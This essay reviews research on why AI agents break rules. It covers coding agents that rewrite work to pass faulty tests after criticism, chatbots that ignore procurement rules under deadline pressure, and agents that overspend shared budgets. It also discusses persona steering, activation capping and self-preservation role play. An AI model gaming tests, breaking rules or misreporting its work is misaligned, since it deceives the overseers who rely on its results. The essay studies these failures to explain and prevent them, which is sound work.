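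Okamoto and colleagues' study of 12 models also mixes wording and conflict. Each model acted as a company's purchasing chatbot and recommended a supplier for printer toner, so it had less opportunity to act than a full agent. A regulation favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took seven days to deliver, while uncertified suppliers charged about $3,000 and took two or three days.

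When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model, and to zero in ten of them. In this condition, the prompt stated the rule as information, not as a command, and described a small fine with little chance of detection. Some models already ignored the rule without a deadline. Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier only 8% of the time, so urgency could hardly lower its compliance. GPT-OSS-120B had complied at least 84% of the time, so its fall to 9% is much more informative about the effect of urgency.

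A deadline gives the chatbot a practical reason to prefer two-day delivery. Okamoto and colleagues could test whether the urgent wording matters by having the certified suppliers offer two-day delivery too. If compliance recovered, the conflict between the rule and the deadline would explain most of the failure. If it stayed low, the urgent wording would be the more likely cause, although the price difference would still give the chatbot a reason to break the rule.

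Stronger performance targets may also increase violations, but the evidence is weak. In *EAIR* (2026), teams of agents paid compensation to simulated customers from a shared budget of $40 a quarter. Payments that were each within the rules added up to more than the budget in 21 of 30 episodes with mild pressure and 26 of 30 with strong pressure. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The strong version also changed the prompt's wording, the consequences shown on a dashboard and the manager's warnings. Because no single payment broke a rule, some of the overspending may have come from poor coordination.

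Agents also break rules when nobody presses them to. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economic settings. Violation rates ranged from 10.1% to 29.5% when neither the user nor another character asked for a violation. Requests from the user raised the rate in six of the eight models. Pressure from other characters usually had less effect than the user's requests, though it had more effect on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B (48.1% compared with 43.1%). A study that measured violations only under pressure would overstate how many of them pressure caused.

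The best evidence that conflicting goals matter comes from an exploratory test by Ozer and Nti. They added one sentence telling the agent to prioritize the specification over a contradictory test, leave that test failing, and explain why. With this sentence, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 episodes, even after a history of repeated failure. Five of those models had cheated in 88% of the matching episodes without it.

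The addition also made reporting the conflict an acceptable outcome, so part of its effect may come from giving the agent an honest way to finish. In the games, forbidding hacks and unintended behaviour reduced cheating but didn't end it. Those instructions required the model to win fairly but didn't cover what to do if it couldn't. Even so, the coding result suggests that the agents could follow the rule and had broken it mostly because they resolved conflicting instructions in favour of passing the tests.

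The evidence that conflicting goals lead agents to break rules is therefore stronger than the evidence for experienced failure, and the evidence for words about stakes is the weakest. The three could still reinforce one another, as the Tokyo example suggests. To test this, a researcher could give an agent eight versions of the freezer task, varying whether the prompt includes the plea about losing the shop, whether the website crashes, and whether the approved supplier can deliver on Friday or only on Monday. The plea might have no effect when delivery is on Friday but increase rule-breaking when it is on Monday. In that case, stakes framing would worsen an existing conflict but not cause rule-breaking on its own.

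## What could explain these effects?

In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, three models cheated in 68% of episodes without pressure and in 86% after a history of failure and criticism. That comparison was exploratory and may not hold up on new tasks. If it does, it has at least five possible explanations, which call for different remedies. For example, reassurance might help if the model is simulating a desperate employee, but it would do little if the model has simply inferred from the criticism that only the test results count.

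### Imitation

People often write about workers who cut corners after repeated criticism. A model trained to predict text could learn this pattern and cut corners when it is repeatedly criticized, without representing anyone's frustration.

Ozer and Nti think models probably learn their excuses from human text. They searched models' answers to workplace dilemmas for the justifications that criminologists have catalogued among offenders, such as claiming to have had no choice. Answers that chose a shortcut contained 3.23 kinds of justification on average, compared with 0.02 for honest answers. Honest answers have nothing to justify, so a large gap is less surprising.

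If the model is simply imitating text, it shouldn't matter much who was criticised. If the agent reads that a previous contractor failed several times and the team criticised him harshly, cheating should rise by a similar amount, because the prompt contains the same kind of text as before. If cheating rises only when the criticism is about the agent itself, the model must be tracking more than which words tend to appear together.

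### Simulating a character who cares

A language model might infer the beliefs and desires of a writer or character, as Andreas argues models sometimes do when they predict text. In one of his examples, GPT-3 wrote that Pat, a physicist, expects a bowling ball and a leaf to fall at the same rate in a vacuum. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen this demonstrated, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first.

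On this theory, the model in the coding task infers a character who badly wants its work accepted, which makes cheating more likely. If so, criticizing a previous contractor should affect cheating much less than criticizing the agent.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots in similar terms, but compares them to improvisers instead of actors who have studied a part. Its example is a chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. If you ask the chatbot to reveal the object and then regenerate the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never chose one. In the same way, a model that has read the criticism may not have settled on a desperate character or a conscientious one. If the agent is rerun from the same point, it might cheat once and report the faulty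 test the next time.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for these characters in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in 275 roles, and the researchers averaged its activations for each role. In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction with fantastical characters such as bards at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. Each model's default Assistant was close to the consultants. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to this default.

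Lu and colleagues also used the axis from post-trained models to steer base models. Steering towards the Assistant end made Gemma and Llama more likely to describe the speaker as a therapist, consultant or similar professional. The Assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters from pretraining, much as its emotion vectors do.

In simulated conversations, emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own nature moved the models away from the Assistant end, while coding conversations kept them close to it. The coding result makes it doubtful that an agent cheats because it has stopped playing the Assistant, although those conversations did not centre on repeated criticism. The frustrated character could also be the Assistant itself.

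### Is it only an act?

A sceptic might object that a system can play a character who cares about failing without caring itself. Shanahan and colleagues agree that there is "no-one at home" with an agenda or a need to survive. The sceptic might conclude that we can no more predict what the system will do from the character's desperation than we can predict what an actor will do after the play from Hamlet's grief.

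Unlike an actor, who has a life offstage, an agent acts only through what the model generates for the character, so a trait that makes the character more likely to cheat makes the system cheat more often. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone tricked into sending real money to a real account would take little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a role.

Lu and colleagues provide experimental support for this reply. They used prompts that told models to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, which produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. They then stopped the activations from moving too far from the Assistant, using a method called activation capping:

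h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's score along it, and τ is the minimum score allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. An activation that scores 2 is 3 below the minimum, so the formula adds 3v to raise its score to 5. An activation that scores 7 is unchanged. With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, capping left performance on four benchmarks about the same and reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, which indicates that the role a model plays affects what it does.

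The objection that one can invent a character to fit any result is harder to answer. Marks and colleagues use a character to explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. They argue that the sort of person who plants vulnerabilities in code is more likely to be malicious. A commenter on their post replied that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so the theory could equally have explained a model that stayed harmless. A co-author answered that the training examples looked malicious rather than careless, and that he would not have counted a harmless model as support for the theory.

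The same problem arises with criticism. If criticism had made the agents cheat less, one could say they were simulating a conscientious employee who took it seriously. To avoid this problem, a researcher has to specify the character before seeing the result. For example, she might predict that an agent described as anxious to please will cheat more after criticism than one described as indifferent to other people's opinions.

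Ozer and Nti's dilemmas come fairly close to such a test. Seven models answering as themselves chose the shortcut once in 700 answers. When prompted to assume human-like impulses, including stress and a drive for self-preservation, they chose it 64 times, and more pressure made it more likely. Nearly all of these 64 answers came from DeepSeek and Qwen. However, the prompt was close to an instruction to act impulsively, and the agents in the coding tasks cheated without anyone telling them to play a human.

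Marks and colleagues also report a result that doesn't fit the simplest version of their account. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message that offered a task it prefers if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. After the words "it came up", the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. A similar bias appeared across 50 variants, but the base model was close to even. The user was speaking and the Assistant doesn't control the coin, so the Assistant's preferences can apparently influence text outside its own turns.

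### Habits from post-training

Post-training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, whether or not a character connects the behaviour to the situation. If training rewarded a model for passing visible tests, or for changing an answer after a complaint, it might learn to do whatever seems likely to end the complaints. Ozer and Nti cite sycophancy research that found that models trained on human feedback shift their answers towards what the user seems to want.

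Marks and colleagues accept that training directly produces some human-like behaviour, since Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly, but they doubt that all such behaviour arises this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seem to get worse when it does. It's hard to see why a developer would reward this behaviour.

If the response to criticism is a learned habit, it should appear or grow during post-training. A developer could check by running the same tasks on versions of a model saved at different stages. An increase wouldn't rule out a character as the cause, because training might change the character too. Another commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues expects heavy training on agent tasks to distort the Assistant persona, for instance by gradually changing what counts as honest.

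### Information in the criticism

An agent can also learn from criticism what its critic wants. The coding instructions didn't say whether following the specification or passing every test came first, and a history of rejected attempts suggests that passing matters more. An agent could use this information without anything like frustration, much as it would use the fact that a summary is for a surgeon.

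No agent cheated once the prompt included the sentence giving the specification priority, which supports this explanation. Ozer and Nti's questions about money offer a little more support. One prompt told models that they had failed several times, had been criticised each time and were frustrated. It raised their measured impatience only 1.4-fold, and the effect was no longer significant after the researchers removed questionnaires with the same letter for every answer. The information account predicts little change, because the criticism contained no information about whether $11 today is better than $30 next week, whereas a frustrated character might well have taken the smaller reward. This is only weak evidence, because choosing between sums of money is very different from coding.

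A better test would separate the facts in a message from its angry tone. If the facts explain the increase in cheating, a neutral message such as "The earlier versions were not accepted because test 5 failed" should increase it about as much as an angry message with the same content. Harsh criticism of the agent's variable names should have almost no effect.

### Sensitivity to any change

The meaning of the criticism may not matter. Changes in spacing and punctuation can greatly alter a model's accuracy, and a few additional sentences might likewise alter how often it cheats. If so, adding other sentences should change the cheating rate by similar amounts, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. Running more episodes with the same criticism couldn't rule this out. The researchers would need to test several different criticisms and several neutral sentences.

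### Telling the explanations apart

Three tests would distinguish many of these possibilities. The table gives the predicted effect on cheating. Its last column assumes the researcher blocks a direction representing the agent's own frustration or desperation.

| Explanation | Neutral sentence of equal length | Criticism in a base model | Criticism with the direction blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | No increase | Increase | Increase remains |
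| Character simulation | No increase | Increase, if the text establishes the character | Increase disappears |
| Post-training habit | No increase | No increase | Increase remains, unless the habit depends on that direction |
| Task information | No increase | Increase, if the model can use the information | Increase remains |
| General sensitivity | Similar change, up or down | Change, up or down | Same result as blocking a random direction |

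A base model may be unable to run a coding session by itself. The researcher could instead give it a transcript of a session that ends when the faulty test fails, with and without the criticism, and compare the probabilities it assigns to an honest next step and a cheating one.

For the last column, the researcher could replace "min" with "max" in Lu and colleagues' formula, which turns the lower limit into an upper one. She could set the limit at the direction's usual level in sessions without criticism, so that the model keeps its ordinary activity but not the extra activity that criticism causes. Limiting a random direction as well would show whether the interference itself reduces cheating. She should also check that the agent can still solve tasks with correct tests, since an agent that can no longer write code will also cheat less.

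Ozer and Nti's coding experiment included none of these tests. Even with all three, imitation and task information would be hard to distinguish, so researchers would still need the version that gives the facts without scolding. More than one explanation could also be correct. If blocking the direction removed half of the increase, character simulation might account for that half and the information in the criticism for the rest.

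### Why do rich representations rarely improve accuracy?

A model can represent emotions, other people's beliefs and the stakes of a request in some detail, yet pleas and threats barely change its average accuracy. These findings are compatible because cheating depends on what the model chooses to do, while accuracy depends on what it knows. Something that makes cheating more likely can lead an agent to rewrite its code to pass a faulty test, but it can't supply the boiling point of a compound if the model doesn't know it.

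Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. It can reliably answer 70, and it guesses on another 20 and gets 5 of those right. It makes careless errors on half of the remaining 10, so it scores 80. If a plea led it to correct one in five of those errors, it would score 81. Most published trials are too small to detect a one-point gain.

Limits on what models know could therefore explain much of the near-zero effect. Marks and colleagues make the related point that a model can simulate a careful expert only as well as its own abilities allow. To test the knowledge explanation, researchers could use one set of answers to pick questions that a model gets right only some of the time, then measure the plea's effect on a new set of answers. The Wharton trial asked each question 25 times per prompt, so its data might allow this test, but its published comparisons don't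 isolate such questions.

A ceiling effect can explain why tone made no difference when GPT-5-nano was already scoring over 99%, but it doesn't explain why the Wharton trial found no reliable benefit on much harder questions.

Post-training may also set a high default level of effort by rewarding careful answers to every request, in which case a plea would add little. The evidence for this is indirect. Tone changed the length of some models' replies far more than their accuracy, but some of the prompts also asked for short answers. A cleaner experiment would test whether a plea helps more when a model can choose to reason for longer than when its reasoning is limited.

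The hardest explanation to assess is that the model doesn't believe a plea or threat and takes it as part of a test. The experiments that suppressed models' internal representations of being tested measured misconduct or cooperation with misuse, not whether a plea improves accuracy.

### What does "desperate" add?

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that are modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion and are produced by internal representations of that emotion concept. They say that functional emotions may work quite differently from human emotions.

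Calling a direction "desperate" is useful because the label suggests what other effects the direction might have. Somebody who knew it only as "direction 83" would have little reason to test it on both blackmail and impossible coding tasks. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) makes a similar argument about characters, using a game in which Callum plays a bard and Roberta, who plays a queen, predicts what he will say next by considering what the bard believes and wants. Marks and colleagues also think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, but they are much more cautious about attributing them to the model that generates it.

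The case against such words is that people take them literally. Shanahan and colleagues worry that the words exaggerate the similarities between chatbots and people, and that a vulnerable user who believes a chatbot has feelings is open to manipulation. They recommend saying that the system role-plays a character with those feelings. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) accepts that the distinction between role play and the real thing means little for an assistant that plans and makes purchases, because the assistant does carry out the plan. But the paper considers such an agent's professed desire for self-preservation "mere" role play, since the agent has no self worth preserving.

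In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers suggests a compromise in which the systems we talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He ties each quasi-agent to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the model as a whole. On this view, a quasi-agent in one conversation could have a quasi-desire to avoid more criticism while another, running on the same model, has none.

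The word "desperate" is misleading in other ways, even to a reader who knows it doesn't imply feeling. It suggests a lasting state, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity of that kind. It also suggests that the state belongs to the Assistant, although the same direction is active when the model reads about a desperate stranger. Finally, it makes comfort seem the obvious remedy, but the coding agents stopped cheating after reading a sentence about which instruction had priority.

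The word may also be too specific if the direction represents urgency. Researchers could test this with stories in which a calm surgeon has two minutes to stop a bleed and stories in which someone panics over a decision that isn't due for a month. If the direction were more active for the surgeon, "urgent" would be a better name for it.
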